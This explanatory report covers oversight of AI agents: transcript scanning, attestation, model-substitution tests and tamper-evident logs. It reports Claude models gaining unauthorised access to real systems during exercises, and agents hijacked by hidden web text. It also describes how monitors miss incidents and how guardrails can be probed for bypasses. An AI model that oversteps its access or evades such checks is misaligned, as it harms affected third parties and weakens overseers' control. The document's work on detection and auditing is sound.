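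These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". And a rule requiring the agent to consider the retired man who gets the calls about jars doesn't help him find out who ran the agent. The developer can also check much more easily than he can whether the agent followed the rule.

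### Searching 481 million transcripts

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the AI agents that gathered the transcripts had missed some. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluator, and found the fourth incident in them.

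The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from security research, other evaluations, training and similar work. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or roughly one run for every 70 million transcripts.

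Review is difficult when incidents are this rare, even with good tools. If one transcript in ten million held a real incident, the collection would contain about 48. A first stage that missed none of them would pass them on among its 9.2 million flags, or about 190,000 false alarms for each real incident. If the second stage also caught all 48 and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the rest, human reviewers would receive about 9,200 false alarms along with the 48 real cases, so 99.5% of what they read would be false alarms. At ten minutes each, one person would need about nine months to read them all.

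The result is also weaker evidence of a clean record than the size of the scan suggests. The scan found all four known incidents, but a scan that misses a fifth of incidents would do so 41% of the time. One that misses half would have only a 1 in 16 chance, so this scan is probably better than that. The people who designed the scan also knew about the four incidents beforehand, which made them easier to find.

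The method would be hard to apply to customers' agents. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so contact with the real internet was a useful warning sign. But the shop's agent visits real websites all day, so a filter for web addresses would flag nearly every run.

### Where reporting to the developer breaks down

The January incident went unnoticed for seven months although Anthropic had the transcript. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company samples 5% of runs, an incident confined to one run has a 95% chance of going unreviewed.

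Reviewers can also dismiss a correct alert. In some cases, Anthropic's human reviewers rejected its monitors' warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026, faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. These warnings concerned training material, not attacks, but a reviewer who has just read hundreds of false alarms may dismiss a real attack just as quickly. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A second person could also check a random sample of dismissals.

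Even when staff recognise an incident, the company has to decide how to describe it and whom to tell. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and said Claude appeared to have believed that its targets were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that this was too strong and that the models had reasoned with a bias and acted recklessly. It corrected its account, notified the affected parties and published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can now check its description of that case, which they could not do in July.

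Companies face commercial pressure to disclose less. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and that researchers then said OpenAI's own agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites. The article also points out that duties to report begin only when a company knows about an incident. A company that searches its records thoroughly therefore has more to report than one that never looks, so a duty to report works better when companies also have a duty to search.

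Some records never reach the developer. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to insist that the developer keep no data, but someone who plans to misuse an agent would want the same terms. The developer can still monitor the agent live under these terms, but it cannot run a search like Anthropic's September scan, in which the company went through old transcripts for a problem it had not recognised at the time.

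If the shop runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on its own computer, the developer receives only what the shop chooses to send. The developer also cannot suspend the agent or replace the shop's copy of the model.

### The privacy cost of central collection

Only a company that holds many customers' records can see patterns across them, but holding those records makes its database attractive to thieves. A break-in at the developer could expose the prices and correspondence of thousands of firms, some of them competitors, rather than just the shop's. Anthropic has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold its models or customer data, which reduces the risk of theft but not the amount of data held.

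Central collection also affects people who never agreed to it. The shop agent's trace contains the glassmaker's name and the retired man's phone number. Neither person is a customer of the developer or would think to ask it to delete anything.

A designer can limit the damage by deciding separately what to collect, who may read it and how long to keep it. The operator's software could replace names and phone numbers with codes before it sends a trace, and the key could stay with the operator. The developer could delete ordinary traces after a few months and keep flagged ones for longer. But if phone numbers are removed, a reviewer at the developer might never notice that the agent had given out a stranger's number. Early deletion also removes the runs that the classifiers failed to flag, which for Mythos 5 would have included most of what the model did.

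Data is least exposed when a classifier reads each run as it happens and stores nothing unless it finds a problem. But the shop cannot check from outside whether the server discards the data or keeps a copy.

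## Proving which software is running, and to whom

Remote attestation can partly verify such a promise. A chip in the server signs a statement about the software the machine has loaded, and someone elsewhere compares it with what the provider promised to run. If outside researchers have inspected that software and found that it discards customers' data, the shop doesn't have to rely only on the provider's word.

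### From a key in a chip to a signed statement

Suppose the operator tells the shop that its server runs release 7 of the agent software. Checking this takes five steps:

1. In the factory, the chip maker puts a private key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Software on the server can ask the chip for a signature but cannot read the key.
2. When the server starts, each piece of software takes the hash of the next piece before running it and passes the hash to the chip. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
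3. The shop's computer sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the measurements and the nonce.
5. The shop's computer checks the signature and the chip maker's certificate, confirms that the nonce is its own, and compares the measurements with the published values for release 7.

Without the nonce, the operator could save a statement made before it changed the software and present it later. The chip also has to stop software from hiding its own measurement. A common security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, does this with a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite while the machine is running. If the register contains *r* and the next component's hash is *m*, the new value is the hash of *r* followed by *m*. The final value depends on every component and their order, so a malicious program that loads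 late cannot erase the evidence that it loaded.

Many cloud servers use a trusted execution environment instead. This is a region that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, with encrypted memory that even the operating system cannot read (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). The measurement then covers what the operator loaded into that region, so there is much less software to inspect.

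The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, named the parties to such a check in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues). The "attester" is the machine that produces the evidence, here the operator's server. The "verifier" compares the evidence with the expected values, and the "relying party" decides what to do about the result. The shop in the example was both verifier and relying party, but a small firm would probably leave the verifying to a specialist.

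That can work in two ways. In the "passport model", the server gets a signed result from a verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the "background-check model", the server sends its evidence to the shop, which forwards it to a verifier. The passport model is simpler for the shop and reveals less about the server, which matters because knowing its exact software versions would help an attacker. But RFC 9334 allows one organisation to take several roles, so the shop should find out who issued the passport. If the operator runs the verifier, the result is little more reliable than the operator's own word.

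### Checking the customer, checking the provider

A manufacturer can use attestation to guard against its own customers. In one of the RFC's examples, a company sells devices that contain a valuable machine learning model and wants to stop anyone, possibly including the buyer, from seeing how the model works. The device stores the model in encrypted form. The company's server releases the key only after the device, which the buyer now owns, has proved to the company that it is running approved software.

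Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, applies the same steps in the other direction. When a request is too demanding for an iPhone, the phone checks a server's certificate and measurements before sending the request to it. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in a public log can read it. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, and the server deletes the user's data after responding.

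The shop wanted to know something similar about its own provider, but a developer that ran agents on such servers would have no old transcripts to search.

Apple still makes most of the decisions. It writes the software on both the phone and the server, and phones accept only server software that Apple has approved. Outsiders can inspect the server software because Apple publishes every production release and gives researchers tools to examine it. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so people may use a server for weeks before any researcher can inspect its software.

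In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it does not control the building or make the chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additional precautions. Any component that could leak user data if compromised must attest through hardware from at least two independent vendors, and a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger lists all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet. Apple expected to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. The Hacker News (2025) reported that in Google's similar service, Private AI Compute, the user's device also checks the server before sending data.

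### The quarrel over trusted computing

In the early 2000s Microsoft and an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, planned to build attestation into ordinary PCs. Linux Journal's *Take Control of TCPA* presented the case for the new chips, which could protect an owner's keys from theft and reveal that an intruder had tampered with the operating system.

Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, a report for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted most of these benefits. He objected that attestation detects a change by the computer's owner just as well as a change by a virus, and so treats the owner as an attacker. Some banks' websites at the time required Microsoft's browser, and customers got around this by having another browser identify itself as Microsoft's. With attestation, the bank could detect this and refuse them access. A software company could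 lock out competitors in the same way. Defenders of the design pointed out that nobody has to attest, but Schoen thought people would come under enormous pressure to do so once the services they needed required it.

Schoen proposed an "Owner Override", which Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) had sketched a year earlier. It would let an owner physically at the machine choose the values the chip reported, but not a virus or a remote intruder, so attestation would still reveal a break-in. Schoen conceded that the override would rule out some uses, such as stopping cheats in online games or running calculations on strangers' computers without trusting the strangers. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, he wrote that the companies had so far resisted the idea.

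An anonymous blog post, *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), replied that an attestation the owner can falsify is useless, like a certificate anyone can forge. Such an attestation can still be useful to a bank that wants to help its customer detect a virus, though not to one that distrusts her. The post argued more convincingly that another feature of the design, which encrypted files so that only one program could open them, contributed more to lock-in. Schoen's proposal left that feature in place.

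In *Owner Override* (2003), the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold suggested regulating the use of attestation instead. Services would always receive true measurements but could refuse a customer only for security reasons. He admitted that a company could easily invent a security reason to shut out a competitor. A few months later, his *Owner Override III* (2004) discussed a compromise by Klaus Kursawe and Christian Stüble. The owner could send false measurements, but the computer would always send the true ones too, in encrypted form. If a dispute went to court, the chip maker could help decrypt them. Bechtold doubted that this would satisfy services that need the true measurements before they deal with someone.

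The Trusted Computing Group later published its own principles. One of them, quoted in Schneier's *Trusted Computing Best Practices*, says that the reporting mechanism "should be fully under the owner's control". This did not settle the argument, because an owner who can do no more than switch reporting off arguably has that control.

The objection has held up well. Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* (2026) reports a complaint from the makers of GrapheneOS, an alternative operating system for phones, that Google's and Apple's device checks shut out their users. On their forum, they say that hardware attestation can verify their system, and that Google excludes it because they don't license Google's mobile services. If so, the measurement works, and the dispute is over who decides which values are acceptable.

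The same could happen to agents. If a large marketplace accepted orders only from the attested software of three big developers, even an honest shop running an open-weight model on its own computer would be shut out. An owner override would not be a good remedy, because the supplier wants attestation in case the operator is lying. Kursawe and Stüble's compromise suits small purchases better. The supplier could accept orders from any agent, keep the encrypted measurements with the order, and have them opened only in a dispute. Bechtold's doubt applies to irreversible actions, where the other side would want to know beforehand what software the agent is running.

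### What the supplier learns

Suppose the agent's order for 40 boxes of jars arrives with a valid attestation. The operator has published the expected values, and the supplier's computer provided the nonce.

| What the supplier wants to know | What the attestation shows |
|---|---|
| Did the approved software send this order? | Yes, if the signed statement also covers a hash of the order |
| Which model chose 40 boxes? | The exact model, but only if the measurement includes the model's files |
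| Did the shop's manager approve the order? | Nothing, unless the attested software refuses to send orders without her signature |
| Had hidden text on a web page hijacked the agent? | Nothing |
| Who will pay if the shop disowns the order? | Nothing |

The condition in the top row matters because a statement that covers only the server's software could accompany any order, including one that the operator typed by hand. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, prevents this by adding a hash of the agent's recorded action to the nonce before the chip signs. In a small experiment, the check accepted a correct statement and caught a changed model measurement, an old statement and a forged action. Sokolov used a software imitation of the chip and a stand-in for the model's files, so the experiment shows that the protocol works but not that any real hardware is secure.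 He also stresses that even a perfect attestation cannot show whether anyone authorised the action.

The second row matters because many agents call a model on another company's server. The attestation then covers only the software that made the call, and the supplier has to trust the model company about what runs on its server. If the measurement also omits the agent's standing instructions, the operator can change how the agent behaves without changing any measured value.

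### Attesting the checks around an agent

Attesting a small program that enforces a rule on the agent, as in the third row of the table, may be a more useful approach. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. The developer publishes a wrapper program containing a guardrail, a filter that screens what goes into and comes out of the agent. The wrapper loads first, inside a trusted execution environment, and the hardware measures it. It then loads the developer's agent, which outsiders never see. When the agent responds to a request, the hardware signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the request and response, and the user can check both.

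Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the response 100 times, and the check detected every change. Generating responses and running the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and producing each statement added a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.19 an hour, which is cheap for a business but about 18 times as much as the smallest server that could run the agent without these protections.

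The proof shows only that the guardrail ran, and the guardrail may work badly. The content filter in these tests caught 54% of the unsafe material, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer can also keep testing a published guardrail until it finds a way past it. A simple rule avoids many of these problems. For example, if the shop's wrapper blocked every order above £500 that lacked the manager's signature, the supplier could read the rule, verify that it was in force and know what it guaranteed, as long as no flaw in the wrapper let the agent bypass it.

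None of this would expose a hijacked agent that stays within the rules. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends verification from an agent's software to its behaviour. Its system, AEGIS, monitors agents on shared supercomputers, where a hijacked agent has a real user's credentials and passes every identity check. A monitor on each machine records which files the agent opens, which tools it uses and where it sends data. The monitor sends signed reports to a central verifier, which compares them with limits set for the task and can suspend or end the job.

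AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that Li and colleagues built and raised no false alarms on the harmless jobs they tested. The detection rate was 75% with the limits alone, and the system needed a list of known attack patterns to catch the rest. The limits also have to be tight, because a hijacked purchasing agent could order 40 unwanted boxes from an approved supplier, within budget, without breaking any. The organisation that runs the machines also controls the monitors and receives the reports, so AEGIS protects it from its own agents but gives outsiders no protection if the organisation itself misbehaves.

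### Who vouches for the expected values and the chip

A measurement is a string of characters that means nothing until someone has inspected the software it identifies. Apple can attract researchers to do this with tools and cash rewards. A small operator that updates its agent every week would have new measurements each time, and probably nobody to inspect the software. If the operator publishes the measurements but no one reads the code, a valid attestation proves only that the operator is running the software it published measurements for, whatever that software does.

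Measurements also describe software as it was when it loaded, so they may not change if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running program. A fresh attestation does not necessarily help, since the chip may sign the same startup values again with a new nonce.

The proof also depends on the hardware, because anyone who copies a chip's private key can sign false statements that look genuine. Birkholz and colleagues note that some manufacturers generate the key outside the device and copy it in, so the factory has to protect it too. Users of Amazon's system must trust Amazon to measure the software correctly. Apple requires two independent vendors, which reduces the danger from a single dishonest or careless one.

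Physical access is a particular problem for accountability because the organisation under suspicion often has the machine in its own building. In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that weakened several of the hardware schemes in use. To limit the damage from such attacks, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components in each of its servers before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors later checks. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address, so an attacker who breaks into one server cannot easily steer a chosen person's requests to it. A supplier dealing with an unknown operator has no such assurances, and should treat attestation as one piece of evidence alongside the order records and the manager's signature.

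### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

When a provider offers no attestation, a customer can still test whether it is getting the model it pays for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 models sold by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers. These firms sell access in places where the official services are unavailable, often without saying who they are, so the figures can't be generalized to established cloud companies.

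Most tests for identifying a model compare the text of its answers. This causes problems with agents because some services return only the agent's tool calls, and providers often add instructions that change the wording. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares tool choices instead. The test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs with different names, and records which one it picks. A model's choices follow a stable pattern, which the test profiles using 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks.

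The test adds up the squared differences between the profiles of the suspect service and a trusted copy. To find out how large a difference chance would produce, it shuffles the results between the service and the copy 1,000 times, recalculating the difference each time. The service fails if the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When honest providers added their own instructions, it wrongly failed them 7% of the time, compared with 67% and 53% for two text-based tests.

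Other tests also do well when a provider swaps the model for every request. *KBF* (2026), which looks for the limits of what a model knows, detected all 155 substitutions in its trials and flagged none of 16 honest services. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78% of the time, and a small change in the same model's randomness setting only 8% of the time. A provider that knows about such tests might send only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give.

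A provider could also switch to a cheaper model in the middle of a conversation. Later turns cost more because each one resends everything before it. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, calculates that switching after the fourth of eight turns saves 52% to 61% of the bill. A mid-conversation switch is also harder to detect, since the new model picks up the style of the earlier answers. When Claude Haiku took over from the more expensive Claude Sonnet, a text-based test caught it 54% of the time, down from 87% when Haiku had written the whole conversation. Long conversations can also cause false alarms. A test that asked for random numbers, calibrated on new conversations, flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long ones.

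Tian's solution is to give the official model the same conversation several times and check whether the suspect answer stands out from the official ones. With four official answers for comparison, a genuine answer will look the least typical of the five one time in five by chance, so one turn is weak evidence. The chance of this happening four turns in a row is 1 in 625. The test therefore combines the rankings from several turns. In trials with two commercial models, it caught 81% of substitutions after four turns and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest conversations. For Sonnet, the 16 extra calls cost about $0.45, which is affordable for spot checks but not for every order of jars.

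For closed models, these comparisons must all use the developer's official service as the reference. They can expose a reseller, but if the developer quietly changes the model behind its own service, the reference changes too. To detect that, a customer has to save the answers to a set of questions beforehand and ask the same questions again later.

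## Keeping a log that cannot be rewritten unnoticed

The supplier can also protect a log by saving an entry's fingerprint beforehand. But saving one for every entry soon becomes clumsy, and a fingerprint of the whole file changes whenever the log grows, even if nobody has altered the existing entries. Hash chains and Merkle trees, both built from ordinary hashes, solve these problems.

### From a chain to a tree

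Suppose the operator's log for Monday has eight entries:

1. The manager asks for more jars.
2. The agent looks up suppliers.
3. The manager approves 4 boxes.
4. The agent orders 40 boxes.
5. The supplier confirms 40 boxes.
6. The agent finds the glassmaker's website.
7. The agent submits the contact form.
8. The agent reports to the manager.

The shop complains, and the operator, hoping to avoid a refund, changes the 4 in entry 3 to 40.

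In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the one before it. If the operator edits entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. The operator can put the new hash into entry 4, but that changes entry 4, so entry 5 no longer matches, and the operator has to update every later entry as well. The hash of entry 8 therefore depends on everything before it, and anyone who saved that hash before the edit can tell that something earlier has changed.

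But checking a chain takes a lot of data. To convince the shop that entry 3 belongs to the chain, the operator has to hand over every later entry, including any that concern other customers. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in his 1979 doctoral thesis, avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the last two steps until a single hash, the root, remains. In the table, "3–4" stands for the hash of the hashes of entries 3 and 4. Bold marks the hashes that change when the operator edits entry 3.

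| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | **1–8** |
| Fours | **1–4**, 5–8 |
| Pairs | 1–2, **3–4**, 5–6, 7–8 |
| Entries | 1, 2, **3**, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

Only 4 of the 15 hashes change, but one of them is the root, so anyone who saved the root can detect the edit.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the shop the entry and three hashes: 4, 1–2 and 5–8. The shop hashes the entry and combines the result with hash 4 to get 3–4. It combines that with 1–2 to get 1–4, and then with 5–8 to get the root, which should equal the one the shop saved. The shop does not need to see any other entry. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this membership proof, so a log of a million entries (about 2^20) needs a proof of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

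A different proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose the shop saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of two joined hashes, one covering entries 1–4 and the other 5–6. The operator now presents the root for eight entries and the hashes for 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The shop recomputes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. If the results match the saved root and the new one, both versions of the log have the same first six entries. If the operator had edited entry 3 in the meantime, no hash for 1–4 would fit both roots.

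*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) shows how to use such proofs when nobody trusts the organisation that writes the log. With the earlier chain designs, an auditor had to examine every entry between two saved hashes. Proving that an entry was present in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data with a chain, but took 3 kilobytes with the paper's prototype.

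### Checkpoints and witnesses

An operator that holds both the log and the signing key can still edit entry 3, recompute the four hashes and sign the new root. The rewritten log will pass every test that relies on the log alone. Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log, so someone other than the operator has to hold the roots and check the log against them.

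A checkpoint contains the root, the number of entries and the operator's signature. A witness can handle each new one in three steps:

1. The operator sends the checkpoint with a proof that the log has only grown since the last one.
2. The witness checks the signature, and checks the proof against the checkpoint it already holds.
3. If both are valid, it countersigns and stores the new checkpoint. If the proof fails, it refuses and keeps both checkpoints as evidence.

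The witness never sees an entry, so the shop does not have to trust it with its prices.

This procedure exposes a full rewrite, because the operator cannot produce a valid proof that connects Monday's checkpoint to the altered log. The witness will not know which entry changed, but if the shop kept entry 3 and its membership proof, it can show what the entry used to contain. An entry is protected only once a checkpoint covers it, so with hourly checkpoints the operator has up to an hour to rewrite it. This gap matters little in a dispute that starts days later, but an intruder may need only minutes to cover his tracks.

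The operator could also keep two logs from the start, and show the shop one with 4 boxes in entry 3 and an auditor one with 40. The operator only ever adds entries to each log, so both pass every check. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains why this is hard to sustain. Each reader accepts only extensions of the log it has already seen, so the operator must maintain both versions forever, and the readers can expose the lie by comparing their logs once. Two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots are evidence of the lie, and the operator can explain them away only by saying that someone had taken over its systems.

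Crosby and Wallach have customers pass each signed root to an auditor as soon as they receive it, so a customer that later conspires with the operator cannot take the root back. With witnesses, readers do not have to find each other. They can refuse any checkpoint that lacks a countersignature, and an honest witness will not countersign two conflicting versions.

The more countersignatures readers require, the harder it is for an operator to show different versions of the log to different readers. If there are five witnesses and readers accept a checkpoint with any one countersignature, the operator can show each version to a different witness, and both witnesses will sign in good faith. If readers require four of the five, any two versions must have at least three witnesses in common (4 + 4 − 5 = 3), and all three would have to dishonestly sign both. Requiring four rather than all five also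 lets the log keep running when one witness is offline.

### What Certificate Transparency needed to work

The best precedent is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of website certificates. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates to vouch that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. A careless or hacked authority could vouch for an impostor's key, and before the logs existed, the website's owner might never have found out. In September 2015, Google announced that it had used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that Symantec, then a large authority, had issued without its permission.

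Google could recognise a certificate that it had not requested because the log entries were public and browsers gave certificate authorities a reason to use the logs. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, Chrome checked that a certificate of the most carefully vetted kind was in a known log before accepting it.

Checking the log took a lot of work, though. A Merkle tree gives a short proof that an entry is present but not that one is absent, so an owner who wants to be sure no false certificate exists has to search the whole log or rely on someone who does. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* observes that work of this kind leaves the auditing to a few trusted parties.

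Agent logs do not meet most of these conditions. The supplier accepts orders whether or not they are logged, and the people who would recognise a false entry usually cannot read the log. The supplier could copy the browsers by rejecting any order that arrives without a membership proof from a witnessed log. Operators would then have to log their orders, but their agents could still send unlogged messages through the glassmaker's contact form, which accepts messages from anyone.

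### Three designs for agents

*Auditable Agents* (Nian and colleagues, April 2026) argues that agents need better records and that these are practical to keep. As evidence of the need, it cites a security scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. The scanner reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

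These are security findings and do not measure the quality of the projects' logs. Nian and colleagues reason that a project without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but counting what the six projects log would have been more convincing.

To estimate the delay, the researchers used Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools. Aegis checks each tool call against a set of rules and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It also writes a signed record that contains the previous record's hash. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to reply, so users would not notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers built the scanner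 and Aegis themselves, and they have not yet fully audited a working system.

These signed records have the highest level of protection on Nian and colleagues' scale. The scale needs another level for logs whose checkpoints are held by an outsider, because the operator may be the suspect and have the signing key.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much each layer of protection adds. Their recorder chains the entries together and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 entries. It then posts to a public blockchain a hash that covers this tree and all earlier ones. The blockchain takes the place of a witness. They tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions and measured how often their checking program detected the changes.

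| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a different version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. An operator that edits an entry and then recomputes every hash is presenting a different version of the log, so the bottom row is the relevant one for a dishonest operator, and only the blockchain helped in that case.

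The recorder added about 48 microseconds per entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that posting the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one entry per second, posting after every 100 entries would leave at most about the last 100 seconds of entries unprotected. Readers also need to know which blockchain account is the operator's, since a dishonest operator could post two versions from two accounts.

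*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental system of the same name that seals a whole run at a time. The system puts the run's records into one file, signs the file, gets a timestamp from an outside authority and adds the file to a Merkle log. The timestamp prevents the operator from writing Monday's record on Friday and backdating it, but the operator could still have two versions stamped on Monday. The system rejected all three kinds of tampering in the tests. The design is meant to let outsiders check the files with standard tools, but no independent party has tried yet.

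Seyedkazemi Ardebili also measured completeness, which Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude from their goals. NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model or an MCP tool. But across ten test scenarios, it captured on average 65% of the evidence that each should have produced, because it does not yet record some kinds of events. An operator could therefore have valid signatures on files that lack about a third of the evidence.

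### Drafts of a common format

The IETF has no standard for agent audit logs. Several people have proposed formats in Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that expire after six months unless someone updates them. The IETF warns readers to treat them only as "work in progress".

The proposals differ on who should write the log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) lets agents with only weak proof of identity record their own actions, and recommends that an independent component, such as a gateway, record the actions of other agents. For high-risk systems, the software must write an entry before and after any action that changes something outside the system. An approval or refusal recorded before the action is better evidence that a check took place than one recorded afterwards.

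In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent cannot forge its own. Both proposals are useful when the agent is the suspect. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to alter the records, but an operator that owns the gateway or the platform still has that incentive. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) addresses this problem by placing the records in independent custody.

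*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for recording whole sessions, including messages, tool calls and reasoning. An outside log could register these records. The draft acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee that a record matches the agent's actual behavior, although slides for the IETF's 125th meeting advertise "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

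| Draft | Latest version found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif | 19 August 2026 | Individual proposal; expires on 19 February 2027 |
| Birkholz, Heldt and Steele | 31 August 2026 | Proposal presented at an IETF meeting; lapses after six months unless updated |
| Hood | May 2026 | Due to expire on 27 November 2026 |
| Emirdag | April 2026 | Due to expire on 15 October 2026 |

Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF to consider forming a working group on auditing agents across different organisations' systems. The request was still at the "proposed" stage on 28 May. The format of any draft an operator adopts now will probably change.

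### Public, shared and private logs

A designer has to decide who may read the entries and, separately, who holds the checkpoints. If the only parties suspected of tampering are the agent and a few employees, the operator can keep both the entries and the checkpoints. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

The shop and the operator could name a witness in their contract and share the relevant entries. This may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain, but they have to agree on the witness before a dispute arises. The glassmaker has no contract with anyone, so public checkpoints would suit him better. He would still need the operator to give him the entry and its membership proof, because a public root contains neither.

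Certificate Transparency could make its entries public because certificates are public anyway, but the shop's log contains its prices and correspondence. Even encrypted entries can reveal something. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele warn that outsiders could infer patterns from how often an agent writes records and how long its sessions last. For example, a supplier might notice a burst of activity the night before a negotiation. The operator can hide most of these patterns by putting many customers' entries in one tree and publishing checkpoints at fixed times.

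A sensible default for the shop's agent would be to keep entries private and have several outside witnesses hold checkpoints. The operator would also automatically send each party the entries that concern it, with membership proofs. The supplier could then spot a false entry about its own order, much as Google spotted the false certificate.

### Guessable entries and the right to erasure

Publishing hashes in place of entries protects only information that outsiders cannot guess, because anyone can hash a list of guesses and look for a match. Sharif's draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and stores plain SHA-256 hashes of them, on the grounds that nobody can reverse a hash. But a British mobile number is 07 followed by nine digits, and a modern graphics card can try all billion possibilities in about a second. If the log contains a hash of the retired man's mobile number, anyone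 who can read the log can find the number. A competitor who knows everything about an order except its price, and knows the price was under £1,000, needs at most 100,000 guesses to find it.

Membership proofs can leak information in the same way, even if the log is private. The proof for entry 5, the supplier's confirmation, includes the hash of entry 6. If the supplier suspects that the shop is looking at a certain glassmaker, it can guess the text of entry 6, hash it and check whether the hashes match.

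The operator can fix this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and keeping that number as private as the entry. If the number has 128 random bits, someone who guesses the entry correctly would still have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible numbers to try. To prove what an entry contained, the operator reveals the entry and its number.

European data protection law gives people a right, in many circumstances, to have their personal data erased. Suppose the retired man asks the operator to delete his number from entry 7. In a simple hash chain, this would break the link to entry 8. Under Sharif's draft, the operator replaces the entry with a "tombstone", which contains the reason for the deletion and the hash of the original, so that checking software can accept the break. A dishonest operator could remove an embarrassing entry this way and falsely cite a privacy request. An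 auditor should therefore count the tombstones and ask to see the request behind each one. Someone may also be able to recover the deleted number by guessing the original entry and checking each guess against the remaining hash.

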